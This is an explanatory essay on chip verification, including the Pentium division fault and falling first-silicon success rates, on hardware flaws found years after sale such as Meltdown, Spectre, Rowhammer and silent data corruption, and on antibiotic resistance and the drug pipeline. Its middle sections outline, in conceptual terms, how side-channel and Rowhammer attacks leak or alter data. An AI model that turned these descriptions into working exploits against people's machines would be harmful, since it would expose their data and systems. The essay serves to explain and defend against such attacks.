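Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof. An engineer states a property, such as that two units never write to the same memory location at once, and a program tries to prove it for every possible input or find a case that breaks it. The computation needed can grow very quickly with the size of the circuit, so engineers often verify one block at a time and make assumptions about how neighbouring blocks behave. If an assumption is false, the proof may not hold for the real chip. A proof also can't rule out faults outside the stated properties.

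In emulation, engineers load the design into reprogrammable hardware. The design runs much faster there than in simulation, so they can try an operating system and real programs on it before manufacture. Siemens (2026) announced that it and the chip maker Nvidia had captured trillions of clock cycles of a design in days. A finished chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes a trillion in about eight minutes, so even a long emulation covers only a short period of normal use.

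Emulation also leaves out much of a chip's physics. Some early Intel 386 processors gave wrong answers to 32-bit multiplications at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and speed, because their layout left too little electrical margin. An emulator running the same logic would have multiplied correctly. Intel sold the faulty chips labelled for 16-bit software only.

### The Pentium division fault

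Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster way of dividing. The method works like long division, but in base four, and each digit of the answer can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the chip later correct for a digit that was slightly too large, so it can choose each digit quickly from a table.

Let $r$ be the remainder at some step divided by the divisor. The chip looks up a digit $q$, subtracts that many times the divisor, and multiplies the result by four for the next step:

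$$r_{\text{next}}=4(r-q)$$

The method works as long as $r$ stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If $r$ is 2.6, the right digit is 2 and the next value is 2.4, which is in range. With a digit of 0, the next value would be 10.4, and no later digit could correct the error.

The table had 2,048 entries, and five of them contained 0 instead of 2. Intel said a script had left them out. Shirriff recovered the table by examining the transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. He thinks the cause was a mathematical mistake. To save time, the chip rounds the remainder before looking up the digit, which can make the lookup land one row too low in the table. Intel apparently lowered the table's top boundary to allow for this when it should have left the boundary alone.

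The chip reached the five bad entries in only about one in 9 billion random divisions, so random tests could easily miss them. A coverage report might not have helped much either, because it would have listed these entries as unused along with many others that the chip can never reach.

A proof suits this problem much better. If every entry the chip can reach keeps the next value of $r$ in range, then $r$ stays in range throughout every division. The engineer has to check at most 2,048 entries instead of $2^{128}$ pairs of numbers. But the proof must take the rounding from the circuit, because an engineer who repeated Intel's assumption about the boundary could have approved the faulty table.

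Robert Colwell, an architect of the Pentium Pro, later wrote that the engineers did have a proof, but it was wrong and the testers trusted it. Shirriff doubts this account because Colwell says the engineers shrank a table inherited from the 486 processor, which divided by a different method and had no such table.

Intel found the fault in internal tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design for future chips. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and other people, and the news spread online. Intel at first agreed to replace chips only for customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy.

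Intel said a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, which implies only about 900 random divisions a day. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, said an error could occur every 24 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. IBM stopped shipping the computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty Pentium, at a cost of $475 million. Shirriff thinks the replacements did little good for the money, since Nicely seems to have been the only person to notice the fault in actual use. But the case shows how expensive it can be to get a corrected chip to users, since Intel had fixed the design months before it offered everyone a replacement.

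Intel corrected the fault by putting a 2 in every unused entry as well as the five missing ones, so the chip could no longer read an empty entry. This was simpler than adding the five entries alone, and the more regular pattern needed about a third fewer rows of circuitry. The 2001 ITRS recommended a similar approach in general: "Replace verification by prevention".

*The Pentium FDIV bug and recall*, a blog post, reports that Intel and other chip makers adopted stricter formal verification for later processors, and that this process found several bugs in the Pentium 4 that could have caused a similar incident. Formal methods suit arithmetic particularly well because mathematics already defines the right answer. It is much harder to write down everything that a whole processor should do.

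### The verification gap

The verification gap opens when designs grow faster than engineers' capacity to check them. One reason is that the parts of a chip can affect each other, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parts. Ten blocks form 45 pairs, but 20 form 190. *Solutions proposed for verification crisis* (Wilson, 2002) reported a rule of thumb that verification complexity rises with the square of design complexity. Under that rule, if a design doubles in complexity, a team that could fully check the old design and has since doubled its capacity can do only half the checking required.

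In the late 1990s the industry worried more about designing chips than about checking the designs. Designers' productivity was growing by only 20% a year, too slowly to use all the transistors that factories could fit on a chip. According to a white paper by Siemens EDA, better tools and the reuse of ready-made blocks averted a crisis. Reuse saves design work, but engineers still have to check how the blocks behave together.

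By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers. The 2003 edition of *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* called verification a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions". Semiconductor Engineering's *How AI and Connected Workflows Will Close the Verification Bottleneck* credits constrained-random simulation, coverage and formal verification with stabilizing the verification gap for a time.

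Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group have repeatedly surveyed chip engineers since 2007. The best-known result is the rate of first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version can go into production. This rate stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018, according to Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026.

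We calculated the last column of the table by assuming that faults serious enough to force a respin occur independently. If first versions have $m$ such faults on average, a fraction $e^{-m}$ of first versions then has none.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Implied serious faults per first version |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | just over 30% | 1.2 |
| 2018 | 26% | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 32% | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 24% | 1.4 |
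| 2024 | 14.4% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |

On this assumption, a fall from 30% to 5% means about two and a half times as many serious faults per design. That increase would occur if designs became two and a half times as large and engineers missed the same number of faults for a given size. They could therefore work as carefully as before and still rarely succeed the first time.

### How much the surveys show

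Siemens EDA changed how it found survey respondents in 2024. It had previously used industry lists, including the members of its own training site, then switched to an outside provider that screened people for relevant experience. Its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises caution in comparing exact values across the change. Some of the fall from 24% to 14.4% may come from asking different people. However, the company's accounts conflict, because its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described a sample drawn from industry lists.

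The 2026 survey used the same general method as the 2024 one, so the fall from 14.4% to 5% is better evidence. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and the rest on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Five per cent of 320 is 16 people, but if the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers.

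A change in the kinds of chip surveyed could matter more. The 2026 participants included many who worked on processors and AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculations). If accelerators succeeded first time in 3% of projects and simpler chips in 25%, a sample split evenly between them would have an overall rate of 14%. A sample with 90% accelerators would have a rate of about 5%, even if neither kind had become harder to get right. A shift that large between two surveys seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

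Harry Foster, who wrote the study, acknowledges that it does not establish a cause. He points to software, security and other requirements that have made chips harder to check. Siemens EDA also thinks that companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers, lack experience. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Matt Graham of the design-software company Cadence says some firms have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people. In a comment on *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, an editor at the magazine suggested that companies might also be cutting costs during an industry slowdown.

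A chip that gives correct answers may still need a respin because it is too slow or uses too much power. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys thinks customers' requirements have become stricter, and he says his company's survey shows a similar trend but less severe results. Some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins and use the first version partly as a test, since real silicon runs software faster than an emulator can.

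More importantly, a respin before production means engineers caught the problem before the chip went on sale in volume. The 5% figure therefore indicates costly delays, but it doesn't measure how many faults reach customers.

The surveys come closer to measuring that for FPGAs. In 2026, 98% of FPGA participants reported that at least one significant bug had reached production, up from 87% in Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). The same calculation as before implies an average of 3.9 such bugs per project, up from 2.0. Developers can often correct an FPGA after sale by loading a new design, which may make them more willing to release one early. This figure is therefore a poor guide to chips with fixed circuits.

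### AI in verification

The 2026 survey was the first in its series to include figures on AI in verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond trials, but 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their work. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so the 82.8% covers more than the use of language models and agents.

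Participants most often used AI to find the causes of failures, write tests, and analyze coverage. They reported higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or understanding its results. Cost was not among them.

These answers don't show whether AI finds faults that would otherwise reach silicon. First-silicon success fell even though AI was already widely used, but it might have fallen further without AI. A faster debugging tool helps only after a test has failed, so it would not by itself have exposed the Pentium's five missing entries. An AI system that writes better tests might have exposed them. Researchers could measure that benefit by giving teams with and without AI the same designs containing known faults and counting how many each team finds.

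## Hardware faults discovered years after sale

A chip design can pass every check against its specification and still have a fault in something the specification leaves out. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two such faults, Meltdown and Spectre. Both came from a technique that chip makers had used for about two decades to speed up processors.

### Working ahead

A processor's next step often depends on a number from main memory, which may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. In speculative execution, the processor saves its current state, predicts the next step, and continues from there while it waits. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and returns to the saved state.

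Suppose a program has 1,000 instructions that take one cycle each, and at five points it has to wait 200 cycles for memory. It takes 2,000 cycles if the processor sits idle during each wait, but little more than 1,000 if the processor speculates, meaning it works ahead based on predictions, and the predictions are good. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls speculation the most important performance optimization in such processors, so chip makers could hardly give it up.

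Processors also keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small memories much faster than main memory. A program can tell whether data was in the cache by timing how long it takes to read. When a processor discards work after a wrong prediction, any data that work loaded into the cache stays there.

Suppose a secret is a number from 0 to 255. The attacker gets the processor to read the secret ahead of time and then load one of 256 blocks of memory, chosen by that number. The processor discards both steps, but the block stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each block and learns the number from which one is fast. In a simple demonstration in *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), the number was 84 and only block 84 was fast.

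Meltdown lets a program read memory that belongs to the operating system. The processor refuses the read, but only after using the data in later instructions. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the operating system's part of memory gave access to the rest of the machine's memory, including other programs' passwords. Lipp and colleagues read memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second.

Spectre gets another program to leak its own data. Many programs check that a request is within limits before acting on it. The attacker sends valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then sends an invalid one, and the processor reads the forbidden data before the check is finished. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that this works on Intel and AMD processors and on phone chips based on ARM designs. They also did it from inside a web browser, using JavaScript,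 the language of the programs that websites send to visitors. Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some ARM ones but apparently none from AMD, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Two decades unnoticed

Google's researchers thought that Meltdown potentially affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995, according to the security company Flashpoint. They inferred this from how the processors work. Lipp and colleagues reported that the attack worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010.

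A design that lets one program read another's passwords is faulty even if it meets its specification. These processors did meet theirs, which described the results a program should get, and the work they discarded never changed those results. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed wrong predictions were harmless for security because the processor undid them. Intel told reporters on 3 January 2018 that the problem was not a bug, which was reasonable judged by the specification alone.

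Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) mentions an early warning, a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of loading data into the cache across security boundaries. Anders Fogh, a security researcher who came close to finding Meltdown, traces the later clues in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). Around 2005, researchers were already studying how cache timing leaks information. In 2013, a team noticed that processors carry out much of a forbidden read before refusing it, and used this to map the operating system's memory without seeing its contents. By the end of 2016, others had shown that branch prediction, in which the processor guesses a program's next step, also leaks information. Nobody had put these findings together, and Fogh thinks most researchers did not believe there was a flaw.

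Fogh suggested the idea to colleagues in Graz in March 2017, but they were sceptical and busy, and so was he. In July he published a failed attempt. Jann Horn, a 22-year-old at Google's Project Zero, had already found both flaws in April and told Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The Graz researchers became suspicious when they saw how hard technology companies were working to add a particular defence to Linux. Although the reason for the repair was secret, they concluded from the effort that the companies must be hurrying to block a much bigger attack.

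Nobody published the flaws for some twenty years, then several teams found them within about a year. The chance of rediscovery, on which Rescorla's argument about disclosure depends, can therefore be close to zero for decades and then jump once the necessary knowledge is public. However, someone could have found the flaws earlier and kept quiet.

### Closing Meltdown and reducing Spectre

The companies were adding a defence called KAISER to Linux. The Graz group had designed it to hide the location of the operating system's memory. KAISER removes almost all of that memory from the addresses a running program can use, so Meltdown cannot read it. The makers of Windows, Linux and OS X had versions of KAISER ready to release when the flaw became public. That was about seven months after Horn's warning, more than twice as long as the usual 90-day embargo.

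KAISER makes each switch between a program and the operating system slower, so programs that call on the operating system constantly slow down the most. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that operating systems had kept their memory within reach of every program to make these switches faster.

KAISER does not protect against Spectre, in which the victim program reads memory that it is allowed to read. Programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait at a branch (a point where the program may go either way). Putting one at every branch would severely slow the program, but protecting only the sensitive routines isn't enough, because other code in the same program can leak the same data. Old programs would also need recompiling. Intel had not guaranteed in its manual that its waiting instructions stopped speculation. After reading a draft of the Spectre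 paper, Intel's engineers said they would revise the definition of one of them to add that guarantee.

A processor maker can also update the chip's internal instructions (microcode), but an update can only recombine operations the circuits already support. Kocher and colleagues did not know whether a microcode update could stop Spectre on existing processors. Switching off speculation would stop it but slow the processor significantly. Keeping speculative reads out of the cache would not be enough, because their timing can leak information in other ways. Kocher and colleagues described all software and microcode remedies as "stop-gap measures".

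### Eight years of variants

*More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2018) reported that by November 2018 researchers had found several variants of Spectre and Meltdown, and then seven more attacks of the same general kind. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) leaked data from the store buffer, a part of the processor that holds data on its way to memory and that nobody had attacked before.

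Daniël Trujillo helped discover an attack called Inception in 2023. Linux developers and AMD responded with Safe RET, which clears the branch predictor just before the processor uses it. In August 2026, Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented TONTOU, an attack that gets past Safe RET. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* explains that an attacker can schedule an interrupt that lands between the clearing and the use and refills the predictor with misleading entries. On AMD's chips, that gap is only two instructions long.

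The TONTOU attack reads 5.47 bytes a second, about 90,000 times slower than Meltdown, and about 8% of what it reads is wrong. It still found and leaked the file that holds a Linux machine's scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts, taking 18 minutes on average. AMD released a patch. According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*, Intel planned no further defence because it thought real attacks would depend on too many conditions, but it paid the researchers a reward.

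Later attacks can be faster than earlier ones. In September 2026 a Dutch and Italian team announced Branch Target Reuse. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines* reports a leak rate of up to 5.7 kilobytes a second on Intel processors, roughly a thousand times that of TONTOU. Browsers and operating systems often generate machine code while they run, delete it, and put new code at the same address. The branch predictor still holds entries for the old code, so the processor briefly starts executing in the wrong place. Linux developers and Oracle issued defences. Clearing the predictor more often would probably work too, but it would slow the machine.

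SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that all the major Spectre variants also work on three commercial processor designs that use RISC-V, a newer instruction set. Defences written for other processors don't transfer directly, partly because RISC-V chips differ so much from one another, so their makers have to redo much of the repair work.

### Rowhammer

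Rowhammer changes data instead of exposing it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If enough reads fit between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row flips, even though no program wrote to it. An attacker can use such flips to take control of the machine.

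Kim, Daly and colleagues published an experimental study of the Rowhammer effect in 2014. The effect grew worse as manufacturers packed memory cells closer together. According to *GPUHammer* (2025), the number of reads needed to flip a bit has fallen over time, so each denser generation of chips is easier to attack unless its makers add protection.

Manufacturers added protection with DDR4, the memory standard before today's DDR5. The chip detects rows that a program reads very often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read many decoy rows to make it lose track of the real targets. A later attack, Blacksmith, read the decoys less often than the real targets and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte.

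DDR5 chips also have built-in error correction. In September 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack on SK Hynix's DDR5 memory, and said they had proved that this correction does not stop Rowhammer, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). Phoenix worked on all 15 modules they tested. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that they used only one AMD platform and one manufacturer's memory, so the result may not hold for all DDR5. Refreshing memory three times as often blocked the attack but slowed the machine by about 8.4%, according to Particle News' *Phoenix Rowhammer attack defeats DDR5 protections enabling rapid privilege escalation*.

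Attacks on the memory of graphics processors improved even faster. In July 2025 *GPUHammer* reported 16 bit flips per gigabyte on one of Nvidia's workstation cards, and later attacks raised this to 758. Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in a 16-byte word and detects two. In *GPUThor* (September 2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues reported 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card, about 150 times the best earlier result. They found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which let them time their reads around it. They describe their attack as up to 500 times stronger than the best earlier one, but that figure comes from a more vulnerable card.

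Error correction handles rare bit flips well but frequent ones badly. If flips land at random, the number of words with two flips grows with the square of the total number of flips. A gigabyte with 16 flips would have about a two-in-a-million chance of containing such a word, while a gigabyte with 114,488 flips would contain about 98 of them. Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips across four cards, and two triple flips, which the correction can't reliably detect.

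With error correction switched on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour but also gained full control of the machine. After detecting an error, the card takes about ten milliseconds to stop the program, which is long enough for the attacker to use the altered data. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

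### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faults exist only in particular copies of a chip, even when the design is sound. A manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, or that developed later, can make a processor give a wrong answer with no sign of an error. This is called silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing from a database because a program had calculated their size as zero and skipped them. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. Several engineering teams eventually traced the problem to one core, a processing unit within the chip, that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core gave the correct answer for 1.1^52. The company tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with faults of this kind.

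Google was finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, according to a summary of *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021). Newer Google data suggest that the problem is more common. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million reach Google with manufacturing defects or develop them early in use, compared with an industry expectation of 500 at most. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. That rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 kinds of machine and was not clearly lower in newer ones, though better testing may have hidden some improvement by finding more of the faulty chips.

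If 1,000 processors per million are faulty, someone with ten computers has about a 1% chance of owning a faulty one, and would probably blame the software for its errors. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours, or 50 days, of continuous checking. A company with 100,000 processors would have about 100 faulty ones, which at that rate would produce about two wrong outputs a day in total. The company could also compare results across machines. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google project, runs the same tests on many cores and looks for results that differ.

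For one widely used type of server, Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the machines with defective chips.

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine entered service | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during idle time or repairs | 29% | 1,099 |
| Suspicious events in system records | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

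Factories can rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each chip. Longer tests would still miss some defects, because some chips work at first and fail later. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it finds back to their makers for analysis. Of the returned chips, 36% show no problem that the makers can reproduce, and only 18% lead to a new test that catches similar defects. Fewer than 2% of the defective chips Google finds therefore improve the factory's tests.

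### The life of the hardware

In all three cases, engineers relied on an assumption that nobody had made into a requirement and checked. Processor designers assumed that discarded work revealed nothing, and programmers assumed that reading one row of memory did not change the others. Silent corruption is a partial exception, because a wrong multiplication violates any specification. The unexamined assumption was that a broken processor would crash or report an error, and software makers had prepared for crashes.

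Intel fixed the Pentium's division fault by filling in a table, but faults like Spectre are hard to remove because they have no single location. Almost any measurable trace of speculative work can leak information, and a defence that blocks one trace leaves others. Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets, the rules that programmers and chip designers share, would have to specify what a processor may reveal. Engineers could then check new designs against those rules, but this would not fix existing chips.

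A new kind of processor takes at least three to four years to design and bring to market, according to an industry commentator quoted in Security Boulevard's *Specter of Spectre is Back, in New Micro-Op Cache Vuln* (2021). If a company started in January 2018, its first redesigned processors would go on sale in 2021 or 2022 at the earliest. Someone who bought the old design just before then and kept it for six years would still be using it in 2027. Rowhammer has a similar problem. The Phoenix researchers want memory chips to count the reads of every row instead of tracking only a few rows, but nobody can add those counters to a module already in a computer.

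Owners of old hardware depend on patches and microcode until they replace it, and these may stop too early. Dixit and colleagues note that makers typically support a processor's internal software for about its rated life, so a machine that stays in use longer may get no more updates. *Cores that don't count* reports that microcode can't always help with a defective core either. But only about one processor in a thousand has a defective core, so owners can simply take those processors out of service as they find them.

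## Antibiotic resistance against antibiotic discovery

Bacteria can become resistant to a new antibiotic as they did to the old one, whereas the replacement for a defective processor normally keeps working. Doctors therefore need either a steady supply of new drugs or some way to slow resistance.

### How bacteria become resistant

*Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens* describes three main ways bacteria survive an antibiotic. They can destroy the drug with an enzyme, alter the part of the cell it attacks, or keep it from building up inside by letting less in or pumping more out. Enzymes called beta-lactamases, for example, break down penicillin and many of its relatives.

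Bacteria get these defences through changes in their own DNA (mutations) or by receiving genes from other bacteria, sometimes of a different species. According to *Proteomic Insights into Bacterial Responses to Antibiotics*, gene transfer is the more important route in the ESKAPE pathogens, a group of hospital bacteria that cause many resistant infections. Through gene transfer, a bacterium can get a complete defence that took many mutations to evolve, much as criminals got a finished exploit when EternalBlue leaked.

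Misuse of antibiotics speeds up resistance, but *The ESKAPE Challenge* points out that even appropriate use creates selection pressure.

### Ten resistant cells before the first dose

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and each has a one in 100 million chance of carrying a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. The expected number of resistant cells before treatment begins is

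$$10^9\times10^{-8}=10$$

The chance that there are no resistant cells is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. In an infection of only a million bacteria, it would be 99%. If $10^{-8}$ is instead the chance of a new mutation each time a cell divides, the average number of resistant cells is higher than ten, because a mutation early in the infection leaves many descendants.

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, ten of which resist a drug that kills nearly all the others. If those ten doubled every hour and nothing else killed them, there would be a billion again after about 27 hours. Treatment usually works anyway, partly because the immune system can often clear the few remaining bacteria. For some infections, doctors also give several drugs at once, since a cell that resists one will rarely resist them all.

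The chance of resistance depends heavily on the drug. *Combination therapy delays antimicrobial resistance after adaptive laboratory evolution of Staphylococcus aureus* describes an experiment on a common cause of skin and blood infections. Each day, researchers grew the bacteria in a range of drug concentrations, then used those that grew at the highest concentration to start the next day's cultures. After a week, stopping the bacteria's growth took more than 128,000 times as much rifampicin as at the start. The increase for vancomycin was only eightfold after 42 days, and it fell to fourfold after the researchers froze and regrew the bacteria.

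Because these bacteria had no other species to take genes from, the experiment can't show how soon vancomycin resistance would appear in a hospital.

### First reports of resistance

Resistance can exist before a drug enters clinical use. In 1940, three years before penicillin's clinical introduction, Oxford researchers described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. For other drugs, the time from introduction to reported resistance has varied widely. Methicillin came into use around 1960, and a British laboratory reported resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in 1961. Vancomycin came into use in 1958, but reports of resistant enterococci, a kind of gut bacteria, appeared only in the late 1980s. Doctors had used vancomycin sparingly for much of that time.

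The first report of resistance to a drug may describe only a handful of samples from one hospital, so it is weak evidence of when the drug will stop being useful. Suppose one infection in 10,000 is resistant in the year after a drug's launch and the share doubles every year. After ten years, the share is about 10%, and the drug still works for most patients. Vancomycin is still a standard treatment for serious infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), and penicillin still reliably kills the bacteria that cause strep throat.

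*Reflecting on Fleming's caveat* distinguishes between the presence of resistance before a drug's introduction and its spread afterwards. *Genomic resistance in historical clinical isolates increased in frequency and mobility* gives evidence of both. Some bacteria collected before the age of antibiotics already had resistance genes, but beta-lactamases were significantly more common in samples from after 1943. The comparison can't prove that penicillin caused the whole increase, since hospitals and sample collections changed over the same decades.

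### Resistance to drugs still in development

Lejla Daruka and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly bacteria become resistant to 13 antibiotics that were marketed after 2017 or still in development. They used Gram-negative hospital bacteria, whose outer membrane keeps many drugs out. According to AMR Insights' *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro*, within 60 days of exposure the bacteria developed enough resistance to matter for patients.

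The researchers also found that some of the same mutations already existed in natural populations of bacteria. To look for resistance genes that can move between bacteria, they used functional metagenomics, which involves putting fragments of DNA from many sources into laboratory bacteria and seeing which fragments protect the bacteria from a drug. They found such genes in samples from patients, soil and the human gut.

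Resistance that takes sixty days to evolve in a laboratory may not take sixty days in a hospital, because laboratory bacteria don't have to infect anyone or survive an immune system. A resistant strain may also grow more slowly than its rivals when the drug is absent, which can hold back its spread among patients.

The differences between drugs are probably more useful to developers than the 60 days. Micro-Bites' *Antibiotic Resistance Potential of ESKAPE Pathogens* (2025) reports that drugs attacking the bacterial membrane appeared less prone to resistance than tetracyclines or topoisomerase inhibitors, which block enzymes that bacteria need to copy their DNA. The membrane drugs still need to become more effective. Some pairings of drug and strain also produced less resistance, which may favor drugs aimed at only a few species.

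Drugs against Gram-positive bacteria, which lack the outer membrane, have similar problems. Some of the same researchers found that bacteria exposed to candidates for such drugs could become resistant to several antibiotics (Martins, Judák and colleagues, 2025, *Antibiotic candidates for Gram-positive bacterial infections induce multidrug resistance*).

### Why new classes became rare

Most classes of antibiotic now in use date from the 1940s to the 1960s. Researchers found many of them by testing soil microbes, which make chemicals that kill their competitors. Later searches kept finding the same substances, just as software testers find fewer new bugs for the same effort once they have found the easy ones.

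In the 1990s drug companies tried a different method, picking essential proteins from newly sequenced bacterial genomes and screening large collections of chemicals against them. But a chemical that blocks a protein in a test tube is useless if it can't get into a living bacterium. The outer membrane of Gram-negative bacteria makes this especially hard, and *Antibiotic Resistance Crisis* lists it among the features that give some bacteria resistance without a mutation or an acquired gene.

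Chemists have therefore mostly improved existing classes. Regulators approved 16 traditional antibiotics (small molecules that act directly on bacteria) between July 2017 and February 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) places only two of them in new chemical classes, one of which was already used in animals and in skin treatments. None of the 16 has a new target or mode of action.

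Related drugs can fail together. Six of the 16 are beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillin, or combinations based on them. AMR.Solutions' *Anti-Gram-negative beta-lactams in jeopardy* (2026) warns about bacteria that combine a change in PBP3, the protein that many beta-lactams attack, with a group of enzymes that destroy most of these drugs. If this combination spreads, every beta-lactam could become useless against some infections, and doctors would have to rely on drugs that are harder to use.

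### What is in development

In February 2025, WHO counted 90 antibacterial agents in clinical trials or under review by regulators, down from 97 in its 2023 report. Fifty were traditional antibiotics. The other 40 included antibodies and bacteriophages, which are viruses that attack bacteria.

In the nearly 14 months between the two counts, regulators approved four agents, developers withdrew ten, and five new ones entered trials. That is two and a half withdrawals for every approval, though the ratio could easily be different over a longer period. These changes would leave 88 agents, which doesn't quite match WHO's second count.

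CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* states that only 15 of the 90 agents are innovative and that only five of those work against a critical-priority pathogen, one of the bacteria WHO considers most urgent. These figures are a little misleading because WHO found the 15 among 27 traditional antibiotics, excluding non-traditional agents and tuberculosis drugs. Six of the 18 traditional tuberculosis drugs have no known cross-resistance, meaning that resistance to existing drugs isn't known to protect bacteria from them. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is also a critical priority, so five is too low as a total for all critical pathogens.

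However, only five of the 15 have been shown to avoid cross-resistance. Too little data has been published on the other ten to tell. WHO's report says in one place that all ten show some other sign of innovation, such as a new chemical class, and in another that only six do.

The US regulator has since approved two of the more innovative drugs. Gepotidacin was approved for urinary tract infections in March 2025. Zoliflodacin followed in December for gonorrhoea, according to Jauns.lv's *Cerības uz antibiotikām kļūst arvien mazākas*, a Latvian summary of a Guardian report. Gepotidacin can now also be used for gonorrhoea. The two drugs are the first new oral treatments in decades for the disease, which has become resistant to nearly every class of antibiotic. Both are topoisomerase inhibitors, a type that did relatively badly in Daruka's experiment, although she and her colleagues tested other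 species of bacteria.

### Drugs that succeed and companies that fail

Large drug companies are leaving the field. Their antimicrobial projects fell from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026, according to *Number of drug candidates to fight superbugs shrinks significantly* (Peseckytė, 2026). Small firms now do much of the work and make up 90% of the companies behind the 232 products that WHO counted in preclinical development, the stage before human trials.

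New antibiotics earn little because doctors hold them back to slow resistance. If doctors use a new drug only for the 5% of infections that resist older treatments, the company sells a twentieth of what it otherwise could.

Plazomicin is an effective antibiotic that failed commercially. The US regulator approved it in 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections. It is active against Enterobacterales (the group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*) that resist carbapenems, strong antibiotics reserved for serious infections. WHO put it on its list of essential medicines. Its developer, Achaogen, went bankrupt in 2019. Cipla now holds the rights in the US and Qilu in China, but WHO still describes the drug's availability as limited.

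Clinical trials are another obstacle. A company usually tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each drug cures 80% of patients, a trial typically needs about 250 patients in each group to rule out that the new one is more than ten percentage points worse, and about 1,000 to rule out that it is more than five points worse.

Companies can recruit enough patients for large trials when an infection is common. A recent trial of tebipenem for complicated urinary tract infections aimed to enrol 2,648 patients. But according to GARDP (2026), a non-profit partnership that develops antibiotics, even large international trials struggle to find enough people with a particular highly resistant infection. Regulators therefore accept smaller trials with wider margins. This gets drugs approved sooner, but often without enough evidence of added benefit to justify a high price.

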